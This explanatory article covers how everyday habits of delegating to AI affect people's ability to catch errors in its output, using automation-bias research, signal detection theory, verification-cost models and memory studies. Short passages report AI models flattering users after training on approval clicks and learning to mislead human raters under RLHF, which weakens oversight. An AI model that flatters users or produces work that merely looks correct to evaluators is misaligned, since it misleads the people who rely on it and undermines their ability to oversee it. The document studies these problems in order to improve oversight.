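# Everyday delegation habits and people's ability to check AI output

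## What it means to check AI output, and the habits at issue

Checking, or verifying, AI output means finding out whether an answer, summary, calculation or piece of code is right before relying on it. AI systems produce finished-looking work in seconds, but some of it is wrong, and the person who asked for it is usually the one who has to catch the errors. How well they do this depends partly on skill and partly on habit. The habits at issue are whether they read the AI's answer before thinking about the question, whether they open the sources it cites, and how often they still do such work unaided. Long before chatbots, psychologists and engineers studied much the same task among pilots and control-room operators, and research on AI has adopted much of the vocabulary of that work.

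Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without examining it closely. One described asking an AI agent (a system that carries out a many-step task and returns finished work) to program something, checking a few functions, and carrying on without reading the code. That check would probably have caught a button that does nothing when pressed, but it would have missed a discount subtracted twice for returning customers unless the person happened to try that case and knew what the total should be.

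Another interviewee said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless, made up of "yes", "no" and demands to fix whatever had not worked. Some interviewees skipped checking on purpose because little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they had not checked, and one started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Twelve people's recollections cannot show how common such lapses are, but they make it hard to treat activity as proof of checking. The same researchers therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how attentive people feel), behavioural oversight (how busy they look) and effective oversight (whether they would find the problem).

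*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework written by specialists from several disciplines, lists three preconditions for finding a problem in AI output. The relevant information has to be available, the person has to notice it, and the person has to interpret it correctly. Suppose an AI summary of a long medical report leaves out a warning. Someone who has only the summary cannot discover the omission, however carefully they read. Someone who skims the full report may miss the warning. Someone who reads the warning without knowing what it implies may decide that the summary was right to leave it out. Each of these people would have reviewed the summary and approved it.

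### Terms

Recall is producing an answer from memory, while recognition is judging whether a given answer is right or familiar. A person who writes down the formula for compound interest from memory is recalling it, and a person who looks at an AI's version and thinks it is the right one is recognising it. Checking by reading is mostly recognition, which can mislead because an answer can seem right for reasons unrelated to whether it is, such as fluency, the ease with which something is read or processed.

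Cognitive offloading is using an outside aid to reduce mental work. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give everyday examples such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Asking an AI to draft a letter is also offloading, which people have always done and which is not wrong in itself. The worry here is that people who hand over the writing of a letter also lose the judgement needed to check it.

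Researchers who study automation use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring a usually reliable system too little to notice when it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. "Automation bias" covers two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error happens when someone follows the system's wrong advice, either without checking other available information or despite what it shows. Suppose an AI tool marks three risky clauses in a contract. A lawyer who overlooks a fourth because the tool did not mark it makes an omission error, while one who strikes out a valid clause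 because the tool called it void, despite having the statute at hand, makes a commission error.

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and complacency and bias can lead people to do it. Researchers often define the word more broadly, and the common definition given in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also includes giving a system a task that it should not have been given. The narrow definition has the advantage that experimenters can count how often people accept wrong output. Overreliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Asking people how much they trust an AI therefore does not show whether they catch its errors.

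### The habits

Eight ways of working recur in the research. They differ mainly in what the person ends up comparing the AI's output with.

| Habit | What the person does | What the output is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Reads the AI's answer before forming one | A sense of whether it looks right |
| Own attempt first | Writes down an answer, or at least an expectation, before seeing the AI's | The written answer |
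| Search-then-verify | Gets a candidate answer from a search engine or AI, then tests it before use | Independent sources |
| Reading the cited sources | Opens the documents the AI cites and looks for the claim | The cited passages |
| Testing the result | Runs the code, or tries the formula on a case with a known answer | What actually happens |
| Spot checks | Examines some outputs closely and accepts the rest | Good evidence for the sample, none for the remainder |
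| Approving an agent's finished work | Lets an agent carry out the whole task, then accepts or rejects it | Often little beyond the visible result and the agent's own account |
| Regular practice without AI | Does some of the work unaided | Nothing at the time; the practice is meant to keep up the knowledge that other checks draw on |

Reading the AI's answer first is the default, since a chatbot replies as soon as it has the question. The reader then only has to recognize whether the answer looks right. Trying the question first makes the person recall or work out an answer before seeing the AI's.

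People can combine these habits. The user who tried a few functions and moved on was approving an agent's finished work after a little testing, and someone who writes down an estimate can still read the cited sources afterward. So a finding about one habit may not apply to a person who mixes several.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Counting how often people reach the right verdict is a poor measure of checking, even though it is the obvious one. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and two people, Ana and Ben, each accept or reject every answer.

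| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Good answers wrongly rejected (of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Good answers accepted | 72 | 78 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 2.5% |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person identifies as wrong. False rejection is treating a correct output as wrong. Ana and Ben have identical accuracy, but Ben misses 16 errors while Ana misses 10 and falsely rejects six more correct outputs than Ben does. Which of them is the better checker depends on the stakes. If redoing a good answer takes a minute and relying on a bad one leads to a lawsuit, Ana is much better.

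A third person who accepted everything without reading it would score 80, only two points behind. As the AI makes fewer errors, a plain accuracy score increasingly favours people who don't check. If errors fall from 20 in 100 to 5, and Ana and Ben keep the same catch and false rejection rates, Ana's expected accuracy is 88%, Ben's is nearly 94%, and the person who reads nothing scores 95%.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise, separates two possible causes of Ben's low catch rate. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they call an output wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for faulty AI outputs. The usual formula for sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate), where z turns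 a proportion into a position on the normal curve. This gives 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 for Ana and −0.84 − (−1.96) = 1.12 for Ben. On these figures, Ben can tell good outputs from bad almost as well as Ana can, and differs mostly in needing much stronger grounds to reject one. Someone with Ben's pattern might therefore improve simply by growing more suspicious. That would only lead someone with low sensitivity to reject more good answers, so they need better evidence or more knowledge.

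Skitka's NASA report describes an experiment in which a good overall score concealed that people were checking their gauges less. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them, and they knew that the aid could err but the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The aided students did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. But on the six events where the aid stayed silent, they missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Their total was still higher because they gave about eleven more correct responses on the other 88 events, where the prompts were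 right.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance on AI. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not by itself distinguish good judgement from following an AI that is usually right. Many of the experiments also used better measures, some of which require knowing the person's answer before they saw the AI's advice. Keeping a right answer despite wrong advice counts as correct self-reliance, and dropping a wrong answer for the AI's correct one counts as correct reliance on the AI. When the person and the AI agreed from the start, the final decision shows very little about reliance, because the person might have given the same answer without the AI.

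This way of measuring requires the experimenter to ask people what they think before they see the AI's answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments did so, at least in part. Their participants therefore made their own attempt first, whether or not the experiment was about that habit. The results may well overstate how well ordinary users check AI output, because ordinary users see the AI's answer straight away.

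### Everyday checking and the oversight of AI

These abilities matter beyond the individual user because plans for keeping AI systems safe rely on human judgement at many points. For example, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Most of these duties now start in December 2027, after a postponement. A regulator can see whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but it is much harder to see whether the overseer would catch an error. The EU's data protection authority, the EDPS (2025), has warned that just adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

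People also judge AI output earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. If the raters miss an error, training rewards the model for it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the result as supervision that favours behaviour which "looks good" without being good.

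Ordinary users can be among those raters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, and the episode concerned flattery more than undetected mistakes. Still, it shows that everyday users' approval can be used to train a model.

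It is less certain how much training on human ratings makes errors harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that on questions about a story, human evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the model was trained this way. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model could therefore learn to persuade, but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When they repaired one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. As they accept, optimising for human approval creates an incentive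 to mislead, but the 2024 figures are not a reliable guide to its size.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that if working with AI weakens people's ability to check it, and developers then train on those people's ratings, the training could reward the behaviour that weakens checking. There is also no obvious substitute for human checkers. AI developers have long hoped for "scalable oversight", methods that let limited human supervision govern systems more capable than the supervisors, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes auditing approval ratings against an independent measure of how well the raters oversee. One simple version would mix in answers already known to be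 wrong and count how many the raters catch.

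## When checking is easier than doing, and when it is worth the effort

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, and this is the best argument for delegating freely to AI. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes a few minutes and no talent for Sudoku. The checker confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are still in place. This works equally well whether the grid came from an expert, a chatbot or a lucky guess, so the checker doesn't need to trust the solver.

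A program can be easier to check than to write if it has good tests. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a customer list by surname. A short test can confirm that the output is in alphabetical order and contains the same customers as the input. The test takes less than a second, and the person running it doesn't need to understand how the program sorts. If the AI later rewrites the program, the same test will work on the new version.

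The most extreme example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It is about 17 million lines long, so reading it at a line a second without a break would take more than six months. But it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody had to read it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

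*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on university servers, which also finished without errors. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the argument for human readers. The November 22 draft was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen necessary steps without proof. Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was right well before they had a readable account of why.

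Ordinary professional work is harder to check, but checking it still tends to take less time than doing it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on real professional tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a finished one, or 27% as long. This saves a lot of time if the AI's draft is good, but someone who spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft can never work more than about 3.7 times as fast as before, however good the AI becomes. The gain is much smaller if they have to redo bad drafts from scratch. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, the lowest estimate is a speedup of 1.12 times.

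### Where cheap tests run out

Much of what people ask AI for can't be checked quickly. To find what a summary left out, someone has to read the full report, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save. A sales forecast for next year can't be checked against actual sales until then. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives patent examination, court filings and peer review as fields where no mechanical check can establish that a document is right. Naito adds that, while someone reading a thermometer knows the number is a temperature, a page from a chatbot may mix facts, inferences, opinions and calculations, so the reader has to work out which is which before deciding how to judge each one.

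A test that is easy to run can miss important errors. A program that also sends a copy of the customer list to a stranger would pass the sorting test. This is a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes the checks provided. The test would catch it only if whoever wrote it had thought of the problem beforehand.

The weak point of a machine-checked proof is the statement of the theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician meant, a problem that lecture notes from MIT (2026) call "specification risk."

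Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. Under that theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The example uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, since Lean would accept the proof. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, warn that someone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove something that is not the Riemann hypothesis.

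Readers can make this mistake even when nobody has misled them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 results that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. In such cases, anyone who took the presence of Lean code as proof of the paper's main result would have been wrong, even though the check itself was sound.

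The Riemann proof was in a much better position. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before there was any proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted that statement. After Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it was exactly what the 17 million lines proved. People still had to use their judgement, but only on a short statement, and they had done so in advance.

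Some theorem statements are long. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark theorem in algebra. To understand the theorem's statement in Lean, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof worked.

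All this checking also requires knowledge of the field. A mathematician fluent in Lean sees the problem with the Fermat example at a glance, but most other people could study it for an hour without finding it. How easy an answer is to check therefore depends on the checker as well as the task.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI's answer is wrong with probability p, and relying on a wrong answer costs L minutes of work to put right. A check takes c minutes and catches a wrong answer with probability d, the catch rate. Someone who skips the check loses p × L minutes on average. Someone who checks spends c minutes and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because some errors get past them. Checking is cheaper when

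c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

**p × d × L > c.**

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the error probability above which the check pays for itself.

| Check | Cost (c) | Catch rate (d) | Loss from an error (L) | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute read, minor consequences | 5 minutes | 50% | 200 minutes | 5% |
| Five-minute read, serious consequences | 5 minutes | 50% | 2,000 minutes | 0.5% |
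| Five-minute read by someone new to the field | 5 minutes | 5% | 200 minutes | 50% |
| Ten-second test | 10 seconds | 30% | 200 minutes | 0.28% |

The ten-second test misses most errors, but it is worth running even if the AI is wrong only once in 360 answers. A newcomer who catches one error in twenty gains nothing from a five-minute read unless at least half the answers are wrong. This person would do better to look for another kind of check, or for someone who knows the subject, than to read more carefully.

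The rule assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss. If repairing the answer takes R minutes, L − R should replace L. The rule also ignores good answers that the checker wrongly rejects. If the checker in the first row rejects 10% of good answers, and redoing each takes ten minutes, the threshold rises from 5% to about 6%.

A more serious difficulty is that the person who saves c is often not the person who bears L. Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask an AI for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, skips the check and finishes in six. The second analyst seems to have saved 28 more minutes than the first, but the two wrong figures are still in the brief, and somebody else may spend hours dealing with them. When people say they skipped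 a check because little was at stake, their choice fits the rule only if little was at stake for everyone.

### Reliable sources and the problem of learning p

If p is low enough, not checking is the right decision. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators watch instruments, made a similar point about automation complacency. An operator with a dozen instruments has less time for the others whenever he looks at one. The best strategy is to look often at the instruments that change quickly or whose failures do great damage, and only occasionally at one that almost never fails. An operator who does this will sometimes miss a failure of the reliable instrument. Moray therefore argued that to show complacency, researchers need more than a missed failure and must also show that the operator looked less often than the best strategy required.

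To show that, they first have to work out the best strategy. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, participants with constant, highly reliable automation had worse monitoring by the model's measure. Moray is therefore right that looking rarely can be sensible, but it may still be a mistake for a particular person.

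Moray's argument also depends on knowing how reliable the instrument is. People who use AI learn its error rate, p, largely by catching errors, so a person who stops checking stops learning it. In Naito's formula, if V is the number of outputs and d is the share of errors caught, people catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). If d falls to zero, their records will show no errors, whatever p is.

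Someone who uses 1,000 answers, 2% of them wrong, and catches 40% of the errors will see eight mistakes and might conclude that the AI is wrong 0.8% of the time. If a check takes five minutes and a missed error loses 1,000 minutes, checking at that catch rate saves time whenever the error rate is above 1.25%. This person would therefore stop checking, even though checking would still save time at the true rate of 2%. After that, nothing would correct their estimate until an error did enough damage for somebody to notice.

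Published scores are not much of a substitute. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found very large differences in how often leading models guess when they do not know a fact, even among models that people use for the same jobs. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

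Astra's 59% is what Artificial Analysis calls a "hallucination rate". Of the questions in the firm's AA-Omniscience test that Astra failed to answer correctly, it guessed on 59% instead of saying that it did not know. The figure is easy to misread as the share of all Astra's answers that were wrong.

Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 20, it guesses wrong on 10 and says "I don't know" to the rest. Its rate is 50%, and 10 of its 90 answers are wrong, or 11%. Another model answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 6 of the other 60. Its rate is 10%, yet 6 of its 46 answers are wrong, or 13%. The rate still matters to a checker, because a confident guess, unlike an "I don't know", gives no sign of where to look. But the rate is not p, and a p measured on factual questions would not be right for contracts or spreadsheets anyway.

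### How many clean audits are enough

The surest way to learn p is to audit by picking outputs at random and checking them thoroughly. It takes many audited outputs to show that errors are rare. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k audited outputs are all correct is (1 − q)ᵏ. Claiming with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q requires a k large enough to bring this chance down to 5%, which is k = ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q). Since ln 20 is about 3, and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small, k is about 3/q.

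Showing that an error rate is below 5% takes about 60 audits with no errors found, and showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600. At five minutes each, 600 audits take 50 hours, and a person who gets ten such outputs a week will need more than a year. If one error turns up, the number of audits required rises to about 4.7/q, where q is the error-rate threshold (0.05 or 0.005 here).

These numbers assume that the audit catches every error. If it catches only half of them, a clean result is weaker evidence and twice as many audits are needed. The result also applies only to the kind of task audited, and a new version of the model may have a different error rate. A company can meet these requirements by pooling the audits of many employees. An individual usually cannot, but checking a few randomly chosen outputs every week would at least reveal a large change in p.

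### A reviewer that believed the wrong error rate

Lijo ran an experiment on what happens when a checker acts on a false estimate of p. The checker was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed AI-drafted briefs, each containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Nine lookups caught every planted error, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and, by the rule above, was worth doing when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

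When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, its checking roughly matched the rule. At a rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, where checking and not checking were nearly equally worthwhile, it looked up every line in 54% of them. At 10% and above, it always looked up every line. It almost never checked only some of the lines, although in a separate test a single well-chosen lookup caught about a third of the errors.

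Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of the briefs contained an error, when the real rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs still contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it checked something every time and no errors got through. Based on the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of losses.

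The reviewer looked up fewer lines, but it had not become worse at recognising errors. In all 20 cases across the versions of this test where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% as unverified and then looked up nothing.

The experiment covered one model and one kind of task, and an AI following the prices in its prompt is a poor guide to how an accountant would behave. But the experiment does isolate one way checking can fail, which is that the checker is able to find the error but has a bad reason not to look. Lijo also used ordinary AI drafts with no planted errors, and all 140 were correct. About 67 correct drafts would have been enough to show that the error rate was below 4.5%, so the reviewer could safely have skipped checking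 these briefs.

The same paper models how long a person should spend on a check. If finding an error takes T minutes on average, and the search is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T). Checking is worthwhile only when p is above T/(L − R), and the best time to spend is T × ln(p(L − R)/T). With T = 5, L = 600 and R = 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. A worker should spend about 12 minutes on each output if 10% are wrong and about 4 minutes if 2% are wrong.

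In both cases, errors remain in 0.85% of the finished work. Until the AI is good enough to need no checking, a better model makes this ideal worker faster but no more accurate, because the worker responds by checking less.

Lijo also calculated how much time a worker in the model loses by misjudging the AI's reliability. When errors are fairly common, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it really is saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses only about 7 minutes. A simulation of two million drafts for each setting matched the formulas, which confirms the algebra but does not test how real people behave. Under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the constant 0.85% no longer held, but misplaced trust made the work both faster and worse in 11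 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other.

### Better models and more output

Real people may let their checking slip further than the ideal worker does, partly because they tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, its user's catch rate falls from 70% to 40%, and the user, finding the AI quick and dependable, gives it five times as much to do. For every 100 tasks the user used to delegate, there are now 500, and the expected number of uncaught errors rises from 3 to 6.

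| | Outputs | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1,000 | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| Better model | 1,000 | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Better model, five times the volume | 5,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

At the same volume, the better model is an improvement even if the user stops checking altogether, because only 20 errors would get through, compared with 30 before. Higher volume can cancel out this improvement. With these figures, the number of missed errors returns to 30 at 2,500 outputs and doubles to 60 at 5,000. The user would have trouble noticing the increase, because at that volume they catch only 40 errors, down from 70.

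Sixty errors in 5,000 outputs are not obviously worse than 30 in 1,000. The share of outputs with a missed error has fallen from 3% to 1.2%, and the user has five times as much finished work. If the outputs are draft emails, the change is probably worthwhile. Naito argues that in fields where an error can do severe or irreversible harm, the total number of failures is what counts, and it rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

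Greater volume can also lower the catch rate directly, because it leaves less time for each output. Reading 1,000 outputs for five minutes each takes 83 hours. If the user has the same 83 hours for 5,000 outputs, each gets one minute. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers helps for a while, but if reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers lets them keep up for only 2.6 more years.

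A computer can run a Sudoku checker or a good set of program tests on 5,000 outputs as carefully as on 1,000. The extra volume is hardest to handle when someone has to read the work.

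## Memory experiments on recognising answers and producing them

Someone who judges whether an AI's answer is right without looking anything up or running a test can rely only on what they remember about the subject and how right the answer looks. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly with pictures, word lists and trivia.

Recognition is usually easier than recall, because seeing the answer helps people remember it. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologist Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each. He then showed them pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and they picked the one they had seen 98% of the time. In similar tests, people scored 90% with single words and 88% with short sentences, where guessing would give 50%.

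Recall is much harder. *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* (Koriat and Bjork, 2005) reports an experiment in which students studied 48 word pairs for five seconds each. About a minute later, they saw the first word of each pair and had to supply the second. When the two words were unrelated, they recalled the second word 24% of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways for the gap between their results to be an exact measure, but recall is usually harder than recognition.

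Software designers make use of this. "Recognition rather than recall" is the sixth principle in Nielsen Norman Group's *10 Usability Heuristics for User Interface Design* (1994), a list that designers still follow. The University of Calgary's *Minimize User Memory Load* gives the examples of menus and icons, which spare people from remembering typed commands. It adds that changing something already on the screen is easier than producing it from scratch, which is also much of the appeal of an AI draft.

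The designer of a menu, however, has already made sure that every command works, so the user only has to find the right one. Users have to check a chatbot's answer themselves, and they have no second answer to compare it with. Shepard's subjects could choose the more familiar of two pictures, while someone reading a single answer has to decide whether it seems right enough.

Recognition is also much worse for some kinds of material. Nickerson (1965), a study of memory for pictures, describes earlier experiments in which recognition of numbers fell to about 57% after 60 intervening numbers. Recognition of meaningless black-and-white patterns was close to chance after only 15 intervening patterns. A wrong figure in a financial summary is more like those numbers than like a picture.

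### How readily people say "right"

Signal detection theory, used earlier to distinguish Ana's checking from Ben's, assumes that every answer feels right to some degree. Right answers feel more right on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages. The checker also chooses a criterion, the point at which an answer feels right enough to accept.

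Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply signal detection theory to judgments of whether news is real. Their formula for the criterion is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. For a person checking AI answers, H is the share of right answers accepted and F is the share of wrong answers accepted. A value of zero is neutral, and a negative value means the person tends to accept answers as right.

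Suppose a person checks a set of answers written in plain, slightly awkward prose, then an equally good set in polished prose. The polish makes both correct and incorrect answers seem more right. The acceptance rates below come from an example about memory for faces in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

| | Plain answers | Polished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 84% | 98% |
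| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 16% | 50% |
| Catch rate | 84% | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2 | about 2 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | about −1 |

The person can tell right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before, but now accepts half the errors. As with Ana and Ben, the problem would not show in overall accuracy. If 5% of the answers were wrong, overall accuracy would rise from 84% to nearly 96%, because the person would reject far fewer correct answers.

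The theory does not establish that this person has become careless and should be stricter. The psychologist Witt simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, and showed that a purely visual effect can change the criterion without changing d′. Similarly, a polished wrong answer may look better to a reader whose standards have not changed. Telling such readers to raise their standards could bring their catch rate back up, but they would have to reject answers that seem right to them.

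### Why repeated and easily read statements seem true

The shift in the table is invented, but people do treat fluency as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* cites experiments in which printing a claim in an easier-to-read colour contrast made it seem truer. The habit has some basis, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, and Hassan and Barber (2021) note in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that fluency and truth often go together in everyday life. But it is a poor guide to AI output, because a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

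Most of the evidence concerns repetition, which makes a statement easier to process the next time. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early study in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge the validity of true and false statements, such as the false claim that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, the same people judged a mix of repeated and new statements. They rated the repeated ones as more valid, including those that were false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

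*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. This is a small effect, already corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Some correction was clearly necessary, since an earlier review had found that 96% of studies in this field reported a statistically significant result.

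Registered reports provide stronger evidence because a journal accepts the design before anyone knows the results. In one such report, *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) analysed ratings from 567 people, who judged the truth of statements immediately, one day, one week and one month after first seeing some of them. At every interval, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, with overall averages of 4.52 and 4.14. Hassan and Barber showed people some statements as many as 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with repetition.

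In the meta-analysis, statements repeated in different words gained at least as much as exact repeats, although only 16 of the 366 measured effects involved rewording. A long AI answer may state a claim in its opening, explain it in the middle and restate it in the conclusion, so that the reader meets the claim three times without getting any more evidence for it.

Two of the findings bear directly on how people should read. Warning them that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the final judgement. What they did during the first reading mattered much more:

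| Task at first reading | Average illusory truth effect |
|---|---|
| Simply reading or listening | 0.47 |
| An unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement is | 0.42 |
| Judging whether the statement is true | 0.10 |

The last figure is so small that it could be zero. So asking "is this true?" of each claim on first reading seems to help more than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. Reading for longer is no substitute, since the effect of repetition was, if anything, larger when people had more than five seconds with each statement. But Ye and colleagues note that the benefit of judging early seems to fade after about two days. The studies measured how much repetition later raised people's ratings, so a person could avoid that rise and still have been wrong the first time.

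Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite evidence that people underestimate how far repetition sways their judgements. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports that people who have recently met information several times tend to believe they knew it all along. Someone who has read an AI's claim in three drafts of the same report may then "confirm" it from memory without realising that the memory came from the drafts.

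It is less clear whether repetition shifts the criterion, as polish did in the example, or makes people worse at telling true from false. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between its effects on true and false statements, which fits a shift in the criterion. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to fit a model in which evidence builds up until it is strong enough for a decision. In one experiment, 81 people judged one-word answers to questions they had seen before. Repetition made them read the questions faster and lean towards "true". It did not change how quickly evidence built up after the answer appeared, but it did when the researchers also counted reading time. Heck and Schmidt regard the matter as not fully settled, and much depends on what happens when readers already know the correct answer.

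### Missing errors that contradict what one knows

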